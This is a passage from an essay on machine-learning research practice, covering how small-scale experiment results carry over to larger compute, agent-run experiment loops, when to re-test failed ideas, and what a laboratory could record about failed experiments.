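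The five models in the study by Wang and colleagues had only about 100 to 190 million parameters, so researchers can use their records to learn how to allow for a different recipe, but can learn little about allowing for scale. For the largest model, using the records slightly improved the ranking but made the predicted sizes of the gains slightly less accurate.

### Autoresearch and five-minute experiments

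Some AI agents now choose and run experiments in a loop. Karpathy released a well-known example, autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score has improved, and tries something else. It can test up to 288 changes a day.

Five minutes on an H100 provides about 10^17 FLOP, roughly a five-billionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The time limit also favours changes that help early in training. Dropout and the other modern methods that Karpathy added to the 1989 digit reader made training slower. An agent with a fixed time limit might well have rejected them, even though they eventually reduced errors greatly.

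A laboratory can check whether the agent's gains carry over to larger runs by comparing the original recipe with one that includes all the accepted changes. Suppose the agent has made 100 five-minute runs, which take 500 minutes in total. Training both recipes with ten times the compute per run takes another 100 minutes, which is short enough to do routinely. Training both with a hundred times the compute takes 1,000 minutes, twice as long as the search itself, so it makes sense only for recipes that pass the smaller check. Testing the changes together also shows whether their gains overlap, as those of the four transformer refinements did.

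Records from earlier searches can help an agent decide what to try. Wang and colleagues simulated an eight-round search in which the system saw 16 new ideas each round and picked three to test. Records from the same small model raised the best gain the system found by 15.8%, and records from four other models raised it by 11.6%. This is good evidence that knowledge carries over between similar models, but the simulation did not test whether the improvements would help a much larger model.

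### Re-testing failed ideas

In the same Stanford lecture, Hyung Won Chung said that researchers rarely remove built-in structure once compute has grown, because adding a clever structure leads to a paper and removing one usually doesn't. Re-testing a failed idea usually doesn't lead to a paper either, since few people want to read that it still doesn't work.

Chung also said that what is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now". The cases in earlier sections don't support this as a general rule. The transformer already beat the LSTM in the smallest experiments, and expert layers helped at every size tested. So poor early results alone are not a sign of promise. A disadvantage that shrinks with scale is much better evidence, and Wei recommended that researchers plot how their results change with scale. For example, somebody who has trained a model on 10,000 examples can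 train it again on 5,000. If the score stays the same, more data probably won't help, but if it clearly drops, more data might.

Researchers re-tested plain perceptrons for digit recognition and evolution strategies for language models, and found that both worked after all. But nobody counts the ideas that failed a second time, so we don't know how often re-testing succeeds.

The reason an idea failed suggests when to try it again. If its disadvantage shrank as compute grew, a laboratory could repeat the comparison with each tenfold increase in compute, which comes about every 20 months at the historical rate. If the idea failed because the model almost never earned a reward, it is more useful to retry when a better base model is released. If the learning rate was badly chosen, the laboratory could correct it and repeat the comparison immediately.

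### Recognising good ideas and choosing what to test

Forethought suggests that growing compute reduces the need for research judgement, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes too large to miss. The example supports this only well beyond the crossing point. If tuning differences can change a loss by 5%, B's lead doesn't stand out until about x = 120,000, 13 times the compute at which B overtakes A.

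Somebody still has to decide to test B at that scale, and the test gets more expensive as runs grow. Wang and colleagues estimate that a typical experiment in their collection costs about $127, so testing 16 ideas costs about $2,000. Having Claude Opus 5 predict the results of all 16 costs about $6. With a thousand times as much compute per experiment, the tests would cost about $2 million, but the predictions would still cost about $6. If more compute also makes new kinds of improvement possible, researchers will have more ideas to choose from.

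It is harder to say how scarce the skill of choosing is. On small, well-defined problems, the best models already choose experiments more efficiently than experts do. But Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. When they hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The low agreement between researchers in TASTE suggests that people also find it hard to choose between proposals. Forethought is probably right that compute makes a good method easier to recognise once somebody has tested it at scale. Deciding which untested ideas deserve that much compute will probably stay difficult and matter more as runs become more expensive.

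### A useful record of a failed experiment

For each experiment, Wang and colleagues record the model and data configuration, budget, reference recipe, exact code change, raw measurements and random seed. They also keep experiments that brought no improvement. Earlier cases suggest recording more than this.

| What to record | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Compute in FLOP and in hardware time | The best expert model by FLOP was not the best for Amazon's cluster |
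| Amount of training data and number of passes through it | Strict filters helped until models had repeated the data many times |
| The full reference recipe | Muon variants did not help a model that already used Muon |
| How many settings the team tried for each method | AdamW looked slow because researchers had tuned it badly |
| Results at two or more sizes, with repeated runs | The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute |
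| Partial successes and how often they occurred | Models that were never right had nothing to reinforce |
| The suspected cause of failure, and what would justify a new test | Evolution strategies needed a pretrained model more than a larger population |

Most of this information already exists in a laboratory's code and logs, so keeping it takes little work. Results at a second size and a thorough search for good settings take extra compute, and a laboratory doesn't have enough for every idea. It could reserve them for ideas that failed by a small margin or for a reason that more compute might remove.

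The laboratory might record that method B's loss was 32% higher than A's at x = 0.01 and 20% higher at x = 1, with the same data and 256 settings tried for each method at each size. It would also record a predicted gap of about 4.5% at x = 1,000. If a later test at that scale found a gap of 15%, the laboratory would know that it was closing much more slowly than the first two results suggested, and could put B aside for longer.
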